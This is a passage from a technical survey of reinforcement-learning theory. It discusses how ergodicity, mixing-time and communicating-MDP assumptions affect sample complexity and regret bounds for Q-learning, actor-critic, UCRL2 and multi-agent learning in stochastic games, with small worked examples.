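How much this trade-off matters depends on what the learner is for. If it only has to deliver a good policy at the end, it can keep $\epsilon$ fixed and act greedily on its final table, and the number of steps grows as $1/\xi^2$. If its own behaviour has to come within $\xi$ of the optimum, then under the second theorem $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ have to shrink in proportion to $\xi$. The corollary's bound then grows as $\xi^{-(4r+5)}$, so for $r=3$, halving $\xi$ multiplies it by $2^{17}$, or about 131,000.

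### Collecting data with a fixed policy

Hamza and Chen avoid the conflict by using two policies. A fixed behaviour policy gives every action positive probability and collects all the data, while an actor-critic method improves a second policy that the agent never has to follow. The one-policy assumption makes the behaviour policy's chain irreducible. Because the behaviour policy never changes, its coverage stays the same however greedy the learned policy becomes.

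At each step the actor moves its policy a small fraction $\omega$ of the way towards a better one, such as the greedy policy for the current table. The critic updates the table to estimate the values of the actor's policy, and must correct for the fact that the next action in the data comes from the behaviour policy. One version of the critic averages the table's values for the next state over the actor's action probabilities. The other, called importance sampling, uses only the value of the action the agent took, multiplied by the actor's probability of that action divided by the behaviour policy's. If the behaviour policy is uniform over ten actions and the actor's policy is deterministic, this ratio is 10 on one step in ten and 0 on the rest. The updates are right on average but vary widely, and the entries of the table have no fixed limit.

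Errors in the critic's table distort the actor's updates, and every change to the policy alters the values that the critic estimates. Many earlier analyses avoided this interdependence by keeping the policy fixed while the critic made many updates. Hamza and Chen let both change at every step and track two errors, the actor's distance from the optimum and the critic's distance from the actor's true values. Each error shrinks on its own but adds to the other, and the combined error decreases if $\omega$ is a small enough fraction of the critic's step size.

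They prove that the final policy comes within $\xi$ of optimal, on average, after on the order of $\log(1/\xi)/\xi^2$ steps. They list six earlier analyses of single-loop methods, two of which achieved a rate of $1/\xi^2$. Neither covered data from one continuing run, and both relied on stronger exploration assumptions.

The constants are large. With the averaging critic, the bound on the number of steps is of order

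$$\frac{|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2}{(1-\gamma)^{14}\,\pi_{b,\min}^4\,\mu_{\min}^4\,\log(1/\sigma_b)}\cdot\frac{\log(1/\xi)}{\xi^2},$$

where $\pi_b$ is now the behaviour policy and $\sigma_b$ is the rate at which its chain mixes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-14}$ alone is $10^{14}$. Importance sampling makes the bound worse and raises the power of $1/\pi_{b,\min}$ from 4 to 7. Hamza and Chen expect that better methods could reduce these powers, as has happened for Q-learning.

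No $\lambda^r$ appears in this bound, but $\mu_{\min}$ can introduce the same exponential dependence. In the lock with twenty coin-toss choices, the uniform policy visits the open state once in 2,097,151 steps, and the fourth power of that number is about $2\times10^{25}$. The agent earns only what the behaviour policy earns while it learns. Hamza and Chen have in mind settings such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where collecting new data is risky and a learner may have to rely on historical records. Their result covers only tabular learning. They leave open whether the approach works when the learner approximates the values with a smaller set of features, which can make off-policy learning unstable.

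### Exploring through the optimal actions

*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* uses a single policy for both roles and adds no random actions to it. The paper notes that Nanda and Chen's method needs more than $1/\xi^2$ samples if $\epsilon$ has to shrink with the desired accuracy. It instead relies on the previous section's assumption that some deterministic optimal policy produces an irreducible chain that mixes. The comparison of policies can then use that optimal policy as the exploring one, so only the probabilities of the optimal actions matter.

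In each round, the agent follows its current policy and estimates the long-run cost of each state-action pair, since the paper minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards. The round ends a fixed number of steps after the agent has visited every pair whose action has at least a threshold probability. With costs of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, 66 extra steps are enough, because all later costs add up to less than the tolerance. The agent can apply this stopping rule without knowing how fast its chain mixes.

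Actions below the threshold get the highest possible cost estimate, so the learner has no reason to return to them, even if one of them is optimal. To guard against losing an optimal action this way, the policy update penalizes changes to the policy, using a distance measure that heavily penalizes pushing a probability close to zero. The paper proves that, with high probability, the optimal actions never fall below the threshold. The threshold depends on the desired accuracy only through a logarithm, which preserves the $1/\xi^2$ rate. With ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is less than four in a million.

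With high probability, the final policy is within $\xi$ of optimal from every state, up to logarithmic factors, after a number of samples of order $1/\xi^2$. The constant includes

$$\left(\frac{|\mathcal A|\log(1/\eta)}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2b},$$

where $\eta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $b$ is, as before, a number of steps after which the optimal policy reaches each state with at least half its long-run probability. With ten actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $b=3$, this is $10^{12}$ even without the logarithm. The growth in $b$ is exponential for the same reason as in Nanda and Chen's bound, since the agent may have to take $b$ optimal actions in a row to reach a state.

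The assumption can fail in the lock even when the reward for opening it is large enough that the optimal policy passes through every state. In a three-choice lock, that policy's chain has period 4, so it never mixes. A small chance of staying in the same state at each step would fix this.

In experiments that included route planning, inventory management and a standard robotics control problem, the stopping rule used between 34 and 485 times fewer samples per round of evaluation. The main weakness of the tabular method is that the agent has to visit every state in every round. A second version, which approximates the values with a linear combination of features, only has to return to one chosen state. However, it adds random actions at a rate of at most $(1-\gamma)/2$, and its guarantee includes an extra error that depends on how well the features represent the true values.

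## What mixing buys in learning speed and average reward

An agent's successive observations are not independent, because each state depends on the one before. Under the wandering policy, an agent in the left state has a 60% chance of still being there at the next step, although it spends only a third of its time there in the long run. After five steps, the chance is 34%. Observations five steps apart are therefore nearly independent draws from the stationary distribution. The mixing time makes this precise in proofs.

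### Waiting for the chain to forget

Let $f$ be any function of the state with values between 0 and 1, and let $d(t)$ be the chain's distance from its stationary distribution after $t$ steps, as before. Then

$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[f(S_{k+t})\mid S_k\big]-\sum_s\mu(s)f(s)\Big|\leq d(t).$$

A learner's table at step $k$ depends on the observations it has just made, so the table and the current observation are not independent. Proofs usually handle this by looking back $t$ steps. The table from $t$ steps ago cannot depend on anything that has happened since, and each update changes the table by at most an amount proportional to the step size $\alpha$. A proof can therefore treat the current observation as a stationary draw, independent of the table, with an error of order $\alpha t+d(t)$. With a mixing time of 2, $\alpha=0.001$ and $t=20$, $\alpha t+d(t)$ is about 0.02.

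If the policy changes as well, the last $t$ steps may come from up to $t$ different policies. The proof compares those steps with an imaginary run that keeps the policy from $t$ steps ago. That run has to mix within $t$ steps, and the learner could have had almost any policy at that moment, so the proof needs one mixing bound for all policies, which the every-policy assumption provides. Nanda and Chen object that an analysis built on this assumption cannot capture the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward. The assumed minimum share of visits to each state is the same for every policy, so the analysis misses any loss of coverage when the learner explores less.

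The Poisson equation makes the wait unnecessary. For a fixed policy, it splits the excess of visits to a state over the predicted number into a bounded difference and a sum of terms that average out to zero. If the policy changes, the equation has a different solution $x_k$ at each step, which adds the sum

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big[x_{k+1}(S_{k+1})-x_k(S_{k+1})\big].$$

Nanda and Chen show that the solution changes almost in proportion to the changes in the table and the policy, so each term is small when the step size is small. Their proof only compares policies one step apart, so the policy does not have to stay nearly constant for a whole mixing time. The proof still needs a bound on the size of the solutions, which the previous section's comparison with an exploring policy provides for all soft policies with the same margin.

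### Q-learning from a single run

When the behaviour policy is fixed, researchers can say quite exactly how much slow mixing costs. Let $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the smallest long-run share of any state-action pair. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the goal is a table whose entries are all within $\xi$ of the true values, with high probability and for $\xi$ of at most 1. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, proved that, apart from logarithms and constants, Q-learning needs at most

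$$\frac{H^5}{\bar\mu\,\xi^2}+\frac{H\,t_{\rm mix}}{\bar\mu}$$

steps. The first term is the cost of accuracy. The second is a start-up cost, which does not grow as the accuracy target tightens. The best earlier bound, by Qu and Wierman, had the mixing time as a factor in the cost of accuracy, so a chain that mixed ten times more slowly needed ten times as much data at every level of accuracy.

The mixing time can drop out of the first term because the next states observed on successive visits to the same state-action pair are independent. Whenever the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment draws the next state from $p(\cdot|s,a)$ regardless of what happened earlier, so slow mixing affects only the timing of visits.

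Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a proof sketch. They cut the run into windows of about $t_{\rm mix}/\bar\mu$ steps. In each window, the agent very likely visits every pair at least on the order of $t_{\rm mix}$ times, so it makes at least as much progress as a learner that updates the whole table $t_{\rm mix}$ times. They add that mixing isn't strictly necessary, as long as the agent visits all pairs with probability at least one half in any window of some fixed length.

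*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) reduced $H^5$ to $H^4$ and showed that ordinary Q-learning cannot do better in the worst case, because it overestimates values. If two actions are equally good and their entries contain random errors, the larger entry is usually too high, and the update always uses the larger one. A modified version of Q-learning in the 2020 paper reduces the variance of the updates and needs only $H^3$.

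The sharpest bound for the standard update comes from Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*:

$$\frac{H^4}{\bar\mu\,\xi^2}+h.$$

Here $h$ is the largest expected time to get from one state-action pair to another in the reversed chain, which is the original chain run backwards in time. The reversed chain appears because the proof traces the remaining influence of the initial table back through the run. Up to a logarithmic factor, $h$ is at most of order $t_{\rm mix}/\bar\mu$, so the start-up term no longer grows with $H$. $h$ is also finite for periodic chains, which never mix.

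In an example with two states and two actions, the state changes with probability $p$ whichever action the agent takes. The agent picks actions by coin toss, so each state-action pair makes up a quarter of the steps in the long run. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=0.1$, the number of steps needed for accuracy is $10^4/(0.25\times0.01)$, or 4 million, for every $p$. The table compares this with the number needed for start-up, again without constants and logarithms.

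| Chance of changing state | Mixing time | Start-up cost, 2021 bound | Start-up cost, Peng |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 347 | 13,880 | 1,002 |
| 0.000001 | 346,574 | 13.9 million | 1.0 million |
| 0.999 | 347 | 13,880 | 4 |
| 1 | none | infinite | 4 |

The accuracy term dominates unless the chain mixes extremely slowly. In the 2021 bound, the start-up term is larger only if the mixing time exceeds $H^3/\xi^2$, which is 100,000 steps here. The share $\bar\mu$ cancels out of this comparison. If the learner only needs an accuracy of 1, the accuracy term falls to 40,000 steps, and the start-up term dominates the third row in both bounds.

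Peng uses travel times because, as the last two rows show, an agent that nearly always changes state mixes slowly or never but still reaches every pair quickly. Some initial delay is still unavoidable. Peng constructs an MDP in which, with probability at least $e^{-8T/h}$, the learner has left some pair unvisited after $T$ steps, whatever step sizes it uses.

The step sizes in the 2021 theorem depend on $\bar\mu$, which a learner usually doesn't know. Peng solves this by counting visits during the first half of the run, setting the step size from the smallest count, and then training a fresh table on the second half. This achieves the same rate.

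These bounds place conditions only on the behaviour policy. For discounted Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy, fast mixing under that policy shortens the start-up time, and whether other policies mix is irrelevant.

### Long-run averages

Mixing matters more when the agent maximizes average reward per step instead of discounted reward. Arda and Eryilmaz point out that discounting itself guarantees some coverage. If the agent starts in state $s$ with probability $\mu_0(s)$, that state accounts for at least $(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)$ of discounted time under every policy, because the first step alone contributes that much. With $\gamma=0.9$ and two equally likely starting states, each state gets at least 5%. A long-run average gives no weight to the first step, so it lacks this guarantee.

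The starting state can still determine the average reward, as it does when an agent always stays in the stay-or-switch world. The average can also jump when the policy barely changes. Suppose the agent switches with probability $\eta$ in both states. For any positive $\eta$, it spends half its time in each state and averages one half. At $\eta=0$, the average is 0 or 1, depending on the starting state. Lee and Ryu prove that the average varies continuously among policies that give every action positive probability, so a jump can occur only where some action's probability reaches zero.

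The unichain condition removes the dependence on the start, because all runs under a given policy end up in the same recurrent class. It also simplifies computation. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from comparisons between outcomes, where the best policy is the solution of a two-player game. Under the unichain condition, a set of shares of time is achievable exactly when it satisfies one balance equation per state, which requires the share of time in the state to equal the rate at which the agent arrives there. A linear program can therefore find an optimal policy. For twenty states and ten actions, the program has 221 variables, whereas the standard method would have to consider all $10^{20}$ deterministic policies. The paper uses aperiodicity only to make the averages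 converge fast enough.

Arda and Eryilmaz make the full every-policy assumption. They analyse policy mirror descent, which repeatedly estimates how good each action is under the current policy and shifts probability towards the better ones, with a penalty on large changes. When the estimates are exact, their bound on the distance from the best average reward shrinks by a factor of $1-1/\chi$ per round, where $\chi$ is an upper limit on the ratio between the share of time the optimal policy spends in a state and the share the current policy spends there. In the slippery world, the optimal policy spends 90% of its time in right, and every policy spends at least 10% there, so $\chi$ is at most 9 and each round reduces the bound by at least a ninth. If actions slip only once in a thousand times, the assumption still holds, but $\chi$ can be as large as 999, so the guaranteed reduction per round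 can be as small as 1/999.

Without discounting, a sweep of the Bellman equation in Q-learning is not guaranteed to shrink the errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, ensure that the errors shrink by assuming that a single state is reachable from all others under every deterministic policy. Runs from different starting states then keep passing through that state, so the differences between them fade. This assumption is slightly stronger than the unichain condition but weaker than requiring every policy to be irreducible.

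Their learner also samples from lazy dynamics, which Nanda and Chen use only in their proof. Let $K$ be the longest expected time to reach the special state under any deterministic policy. With a suitable measure of error, each application of the lazy Bellman equation multiplies the error by at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K2^K}\right)^{1/(K+1)}.$$

For $K=10$, the reduction is about nine parts in a million. The number of samples still grows only as $1/\xi^2$. Earlier bounds under the unichain condition grew as $1/\xi^6$ and $1/\xi^9$, so halving $\xi$ multiplied them by 64 and 512 instead of 4. Other earlier results reached $1/\xi^2$ only by assuming that errors shrink.

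Lee and Ryu drop every condition on the environment. They use a form of policy mirror descent that keeps all action probabilities above a fixed minimum. They prove that it comes close to the best average reward achievable by policies that give every action positive probability. In the stay-or-switch world, this restriction barely lowers the average reward, because an agent that almost always chooses the better action averages nearly 1. The loss is much larger if a state offers a safe action that earns 1 and stays there, and an unsafe one that leads to a trap with no reward and no exit. The best policy averages 1, but any policy with a positive chance of taking the unsafe action eventually falls into the trap and averages 0. Even a policy that heads directly for the trap therefore meets the guarantee.

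| Work | Condition on the environment | Source of data | Samples for accuracy $\xi$ | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arda and Eryilmaz, tabular method | Every policy ergodic | Simulator | $1/\xi^2$ | Best policy |
| Chen and colleagues | One state reachable under every deterministic policy | Simulator or single run | $1/\xi^2$ | Best policy |
| Lee and Ryu | None | Simulator | $1/\xi^6$ | Policies with positive action probabilities |

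The last rate comes from Arda and Eryilmaz's own comparison. The stay-or-switch world meets neither of the first two conditions, although an agent can cross it in one step.

### Diameter and span

The diameter measures that ease of travel directly. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it as a way to describe an MDP's transitions. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest on average. The diameter $D$ is the longest of these expected times:

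$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\min_\pi\mathbb E_\pi\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s'\big].$$

A finite MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating. The diameter is a property of the environment and allows a different policy for each pair of start and target states, whereas the mixing time is defined for a single policy, which may be bad at getting from one state to another. An earlier version of *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* presents the diameter as a more natural measure than the mixing time.

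The span measures how much the starting state matters to an agent that acts optimally. Let $b(s)$ be the total reward the agent expects from $s$ onward in excess of the best long-run average, suitably averaged if the total oscillates. The span is $\max_s b(s)-\min_s b(s)$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most the diameter $D$, because an agent in a poor state can reach a good one in at most $D$ steps on average and loses at most 1 per step on the way.

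The next table lists all three measures for the stay-or-switch world, Nanda and Chen's ring, and a combination lock with twenty choices and two actions per state. In the ring, only one of the ten actions moves the agent, always in the same direction, so an agent that acts uniformly at random moves in 10% of steps. The agent earns 1 for moving and 0 for staying. In the lock, the agent earns 1 only for an action taken in the open state.

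| | Diameter | Span | Mixing time with uniformly random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-or-switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 19 | 0 | about 210 |
| Lock | 20 | 0.95 | 2 |

The ring has a span of zero because an agent can earn 1 at every step wherever it starts. The lock mixes in two steps because half of all actions send the agent back to the start and erase its history. But the agent still needs more than two million steps on average to open it. The lock is hard to open because the open state has a tiny stationary probability, which the mixing time does not measure.

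### Exploring by optimism

Jaksch and colleagues measure a learner by its regret, the reward it loses relative to the best long-run average $g^*$:

$$\text{regret after } T \text{ steps}=Tg^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t.$$

The UCRL2 algorithm uses the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and keeps a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities around the observed averages. It then finds the most favourable MDP within those ranges and follows the optimal policy for it. Once the agent has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, the algorithm updates the ranges and plans again.

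An action the agent has rarely tried has a wide range, so the agent plans as if it might lead somewhere excellent. If the agent goes there and finds nothing, the range narrows and the plan changes. This resembles starting Q-learning with high initial values, but the ranges narrow only as evidence accumulates, so a short run of bad luck does not rule out a good action. The agent also plans entire routes, so once it knows the first ten correct actions of a lock, it can repeat them and test the eleventh. An agent that explores by coin toss has to repeat all ten by luck first.

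In any communicating MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, UCRL2's regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms, so its average loss per step goes to zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average loss in the twenty-choice lock falls below 0.1 after about 35 million steps. Doubling the number of choices to forty raises this to about 540 million steps, or 15 times as many, while it multiplies the coin-tossing agent's average wait by about a million.

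Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$ over all MDPs with a given diameter. Many later algorithms use the same principle of optimism. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019), for example, says that optimism allows tools from simpler single-state problems to be applied to MDPs.

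### What every-policy ergodicity removes

Another kind of bound describes how regret grows in a fixed MDP for a learner that performs well in every MDP of a given class. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) reviews the case where every policy is ergodic. The lowest possible regret in that case grows as a constant times $\log T$, and practical algorithms achieve it. The earliest one tested each policy as a separate option, and because there are so many policies, it needed an immense start-up period. A later one scores each action in each state and takes the action with the highest score.

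These logarithmic bounds are not directly comparable with $DS\sqrt{AT}$, which covers the worst MDP for each length of run. UCRL2 also has logarithmic regret in a fixed MDP. The difference between the two settings is in the constant. In communicating MDPs, Boone and Maillard show that the best constant depends on three requirements at once:

- The agent must try inferior actions often enough to rule out alternatives in which they are better.
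- It must visit all the optimal regions of the environment much more often than the inferior ones, even if one region would be enough to earn the best average.
- It must be able to make all these visits along routes that the environment allows.

They prove that computing the constant is at least as hard as any problem in a class believed to lie well beyond NP. They leave finding an algorithm that achieves the constant to future work.

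Requiring an agent to visit every optimal region can reduce its average reward when the regions are far apart. Suppose the agent can earn the best known reward by standing still in either of two distant places. It has to keep travelling between them to check that it has not undervalued one, and it may earn nothing on the way.

If every policy visits every state, the agent doesn't need to plan any of this travel. In the slippery world, an agent that always tries to be in right still spends 10% of its time in left. It can follow the best policy it knows and wait for each state to come up, so it only has to explore which action to take there. It loses no extra reward by exploring states. The every-policy assumption therefore removes much of the exploration problem, though it appears to be a technical condition for solving it.

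Even when every joint policy mixes, an agent can wait a long time to reach a state. If actions slip one time in a thousand, an agent that tries to stay in the right state reaches the left state about once in a thousand steps. An agent that deliberately switches gets there at the next step but goes one step without reward.

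## Who controls coverage when several agents act

In a stochastic game, the next state depends on every agent's action, so one agent may be unable to reach some states however it explores. The one-policy assumption allows this, because the joint policy that reaches every state may require an action that another agent never takes. The every-policy assumption rules it out by requiring that play reach every state whichever joint policy the agents follow.

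### A door that opens only if both agents push

Two agents stand outside a room. At each step, each agent either pushes the door or waits. If both push, the door opens and they are inside at the next step. Otherwise they stay outside. They always return outside after one step inside.

Suppose that, when outside, the first agent pushes with probability $x$ and the second with probability $y$. With outside first and inside second, the state chain has the matrix

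$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1-xy & xy\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The agents spend a share $xy/(1+xy)$ of their time inside. If each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to push, the share is 20%. If the first always pushes and the second pushes on one step in a hundred, it is about 1%. If the second never pushes, the share is zero for every $x$, so the first agent never sees the inside, whether it pushes at every step, chooses at random or plans optimistically.

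Once the second agent fixes its policy, the first agent faces an ordinary MDP. That MDP is communicating if $y$ is positive but not if $y$ is zero, and the first agent cannot control which case applies. The game as a whole satisfies the one-policy assumption in both cases, because some joint policy, such as both agents choosing actions by coin toss, produces an irreducible chain.

The second agent may have a reason not to push. Suppose each step that begins inside gives the first agent a reward of 1 and the second agent a reward of −1. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is always the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In this game the second agent never pushes in equilibrium, because if it did, the first would always push, and the second would then do better to stop. As the two agents improve,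 they therefore visit the inside less and less often.

### Conditions on every joint action

The most demanding condition in this literature requires that every joint action $a$ can lead from any state $s$ to any state $s'$ in a single step, so $p(s'|s,a)>0$ in every case. Sayin and colleagues report that Leslie, Perkins and Xu assumed this in 2020 when they proved that a continuous-time learning process converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

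Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) still assume the condition in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, where agents observe only the state and their own actions and rewards. They prove that the agents approach an equilibrium in two-agent zero-sum games and in games where any number of agents share the same rewards. The remaining error is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest reward, where $\epsilon$ is the exploration rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, exploring on 1% of steps allows an error of up to 2.

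These agents already take every action with positive probability, so coverage alone would not require such a strong condition. Donmez and colleagues say that weaker conditions would complicate the proof for games with shared rewards, and leave those conditions to future work.

Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, allow more than one step. They call a game ergodic if there is a fixed time $T$ such that play starting in any state has a positive probability of being in each state after $T$ steps, "for any actions taken". For example, suppose a faulty door opens on half of all steps, whatever the agents do. This game violates the one-step condition, because the agents never spend two steps in a row inside. But it satisfies Baudin and Laraki's condition with $T=2$, because the agents could be in either state after two steps, wherever they started.

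Under this condition, Baudin and Laraki prove convergence to equilibrium for versions of fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the average of what the others have done so far. Their results cover zero-sum games and games with shared rewards. They justify the condition by saying that agents can learn only if they visit all states infinitely often, but agents can do that under a weaker condition. If the door opens at every step, the agents alternate between outside and inside, so they visit both states infinitely often. The game still isn't ergodic in this sense, because the agents' position after $T$ steps depends on where they started.

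A condition from Hoffman and Karp's *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) covers the alternating game. As Sayin and colleagues report it, every deterministic joint policy must produce an irreducible chain. Kalathil and colleagues also require this of randomized policies. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023), Cai, Wei and colleagues require that the expected time to get from one state to another be at most some constant $L$ under any pair of policies.

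In a finite game, these three conditions are equivalent. To see why, apply the deletion procedure from the section on assuming ergodicity of every policy or of one, with joint actions in place of actions. If every deterministic joint policy is irreducible, the procedure deletes every state for any target $t$. From each state, every joint action then has a positive chance of leading to $t$ or to a state that the procedure deleted earlier. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive transition probability. Whatever the agents do, play reaches $t$ within $|\mathcal S|$ steps with probability at least

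$$p_{\min}^{|\mathcal S|},$$

so the expected wait is at most $|\mathcal S|/p_{\min}^{|\mathcal S|}$. This holds even if the agents change their policies at every step or choose their actions to avoid $t$.

Sayin and colleagues state one of their two assumptions in nearly this form. Given any two states and "any infinite sequence of actions", the second state must be reachable from the first within some number of steps $n$. The wording doesn't specify whether the sequence is fixed in advance, which can matter. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two rooms an agent enters next, and in each room a different action leads to a pit. An agent that looks at the room before acting can avoid the pit forever, but an agent following a sequence fixed in advance cannot be sure to avoid it. The proof requires states to be visited however the agents play, so the actions must be allowed to depend on the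 states. Read this way, the assumption is equivalent to Hoffman and Karp's.

Cai and colleagues use their version to prove that the agents' current policies, and not only an average of past policies, approach equilibrium. The distance from equilibrium after $t$ steps is of order $t^{-1/(9+\kappa)}$ for any $\kappa>0$, with a constant that grows as $L^{2+1/\kappa}$. Lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.1 improves the rate slightly, but the constant then grows as $L^{12}$ instead of $L^3$. The bound on travel times also limits how much the agents' value estimates for other states can change between two visits to the same state. Without it, an agent might return to a state and find that the best action there had changed completely.

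### Conditions on some joint action

Other work requires only that the agents could reach every state if they acted together. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) assumes that for any two states, some sequence of joint actions has a positive probability of leading from the first to the second. The weaker of Sayin and colleagues' two assumptions likewise requires "at least one sequence of actions" that does this. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) assumes that the state chain is irreducible when the agents choose uniformly among all joint actions.

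All three are the communicating condition applied to joint actions. If every agent independently gives each of its actions positive probability, every joint action has positive probability. In a game that meets the condition, the agents' chain is therefore irreducible, as it is for a single agent.

Chen and colleagues assume that at least one joint policy produces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. Aperiodicity is the only added requirement. The version of the door game in which the door opens at every step satisfies the other three assumptions but not this one. The original door game satisfies all four.

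These conditions guarantee that coverage is possible, but the agents have to provide it by exploring. Arslan and Yüksel's method divides time into long phases. During a phase, each agent runs Q-learning and keeps one policy, but takes a random action on a small fraction of steps. Because no agent changes its policy during the phase, each one faces a fixed MDP. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is far from the best reply it has learned randomly either switches to a better policy or keeps the old one. This randomness prevents the agents from endlessly switching at the same time.

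Arslan and Yüksel apply this to games in which agents can always reach an equilibrium by switching to best replies one at a time. Games with shared rewards are the main example. If the phases grow longer without limit, the probability that the agents' policies form an equilibrium approaches 1.

Even with full coverage, the agents may learn a poor equilibrium. Suppose both agents in the door game receive 1 for each step that begins inside, and both lose 0.1 for each agent that pushes. If both always push, the value from outside is about 3.7. If neither pushes, the value is 0, but this is also an equilibrium because pushing alone loses 0.1 and achieves nothing. Now suppose each agent acts at random on 10% of steps, so that it pushes on 5%. The expected gain from pushing is then about 0.045, which is less than the 0.1 penalty. The agents get inside about once in 400 steps and find out what being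 inside is worth, but they still learn not to push.

D'Andrea and Light study games with any number of agents and any rewards. Each agent mixes its policy with uniformly random actions, at a rate of $1/\ln(e+t)$ at step $t$. This rate falls to zero slowly and is still about 7% after a million steps. Because all the agents explore, every state and joint action has a positive probability of occurring within a bounded number of steps, whatever has happened before. This probability shrinks as exploration fades and also depends on the number of agents.

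The proven guarantee is that, in the long run, no agent could have raised its average payoff by always taking one fixed action in some state, with each visit judged by the policies in use at the time. The proof does not establish that the policies converge. Each state counts in proportion to how often the agents visit it, so the guarantee is weak for states they rarely enter.

The table lists the conditions from strongest to weakest. Each example satisfies the condition in its row but none of the stronger ones.

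| Condition on the game | Example | Work that assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| Any state can follow any other in one step, under every joint action | The door opens at random, and the agents leave at random | Leslie, Perkins and Xu; Donmez and colleagues |
| Any state is possible after exactly $T$ steps, whatever the actions | The door opens at random, and the agents always leave | Baudin and Laraki |
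| Every joint policy produces an irreducible chain | The door always opens, and the agents always leave | Hoffman and Karp; Kalathil and colleagues; Cai and colleagues; Sayin and colleagues, for exact convergence |
| Some joint policy produces an irreducible chain | The door opens only if both agents push | Arslan and Yüksel; D'Andrea and Light; Chen and colleagues, who add aperiodicity; Sayin and colleagues, for approximate convergence |

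### One algorithm under both assumptions

Sayin and colleagues analyse the same algorithm for zero-sum games under two of these conditions, which makes it possible to see what the stronger one adds. Each agent $i$ keeps a table $q(s,a^i)$ with the values of its own actions and a separate estimate $v(s)$ of the value of each state. When it visits a state for the $c$-th time, it chooses an action using a softmax of $q$ with temperature $\tau_c$. After receiving the reward $r$ and observing the next state $s'$, it makes two updates:

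$$q(s,a^i)\leftarrow q(s,a^i)+\min\left\{1,\frac{\alpha_c}{\pi^i(a^i|s)}\right\}\big[r+\gamma v(s')-q(s,a^i)\big],$$

$$v(s)\leftarrow v(s)+\beta_c\Big[\sum_{b}\pi^i(b|s)\,q(s,b)-v(s)\Big].$$

The agent updates rare actions less often. Dividing the step size by the action's probability compensates for this, so every entry for a state moves at the same rate on average.

The step size $\beta_c$ shrinks faster than $\alpha_c$, so the state values change more slowly than the action values. In each state, the agents therefore effectively play a one-step game whose payoffs hardly change, and each agent's table $q$ has time to adjust to its opponent's current behavior. But the step sizes depend on how often the agents have visited each state, so in a rarely visited state, even the action values can fall behind the state values elsewhere. The proof still holds if the agents visit all states at comparable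 frequencies, which is a stronger requirement than visiting each one infinitely often.

The first case of the theorem assumes only the communicating condition, and the temperature falls to a positive limit $\tau_\infty$. If no value can exceed $D$ in size, the softmax gives each of an agent's $m$ actions a probability of at least $e^{-2D/\tau}/m$ at temperature $\tau$. Both agents' policies are therefore soft with a common margin, and together they keep visiting every state. With probability 1, the value estimates end up within

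$$\tau_\infty\,\ln(m_1m_2)\,\frac{2+\theta-\theta\gamma}{(1-\theta\gamma)(1-\gamma)}$$

of the equilibrium values, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the largest numbers of actions available to the two agents and $\theta$ is any number between 1 and $1/\gamma$.

In the zero-sum door game with a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is about 291 times $\tau_\infty$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires a limiting temperature of about 0.00034. Once the estimates have settled, the second agent almost never pushes, so the first is nearly indifferent and pushes half the time. Pushing would then lower the second agent's expected return by about 0.45. At that temperature, the softmax gives pushing a probability below $10^{-500}$. The theorem still applies because the probability is positive, but the door would almost certainly not open within a human lifetime.

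At a temperature of 0.1, the second agent pushes on about 1% of steps, and the agents get inside about once in 200 steps. The guaranteed error is now 29, which is useless because no value in the game exceeds 10. The actual error is only about 0.04, so the bound is very loose in this game.

In the second case, the temperature falls to zero and the value estimates converge exactly. The agents' own exploration then fades, so Sayin and colleagues assume that play can reach every state under any sequence of actions. The communicating condition isn't enough for this proof, as the door game shows. As the second agent pushes less and less, the share of time inside falls to zero, and the agents no longer visit the two states at comparable frequencies.

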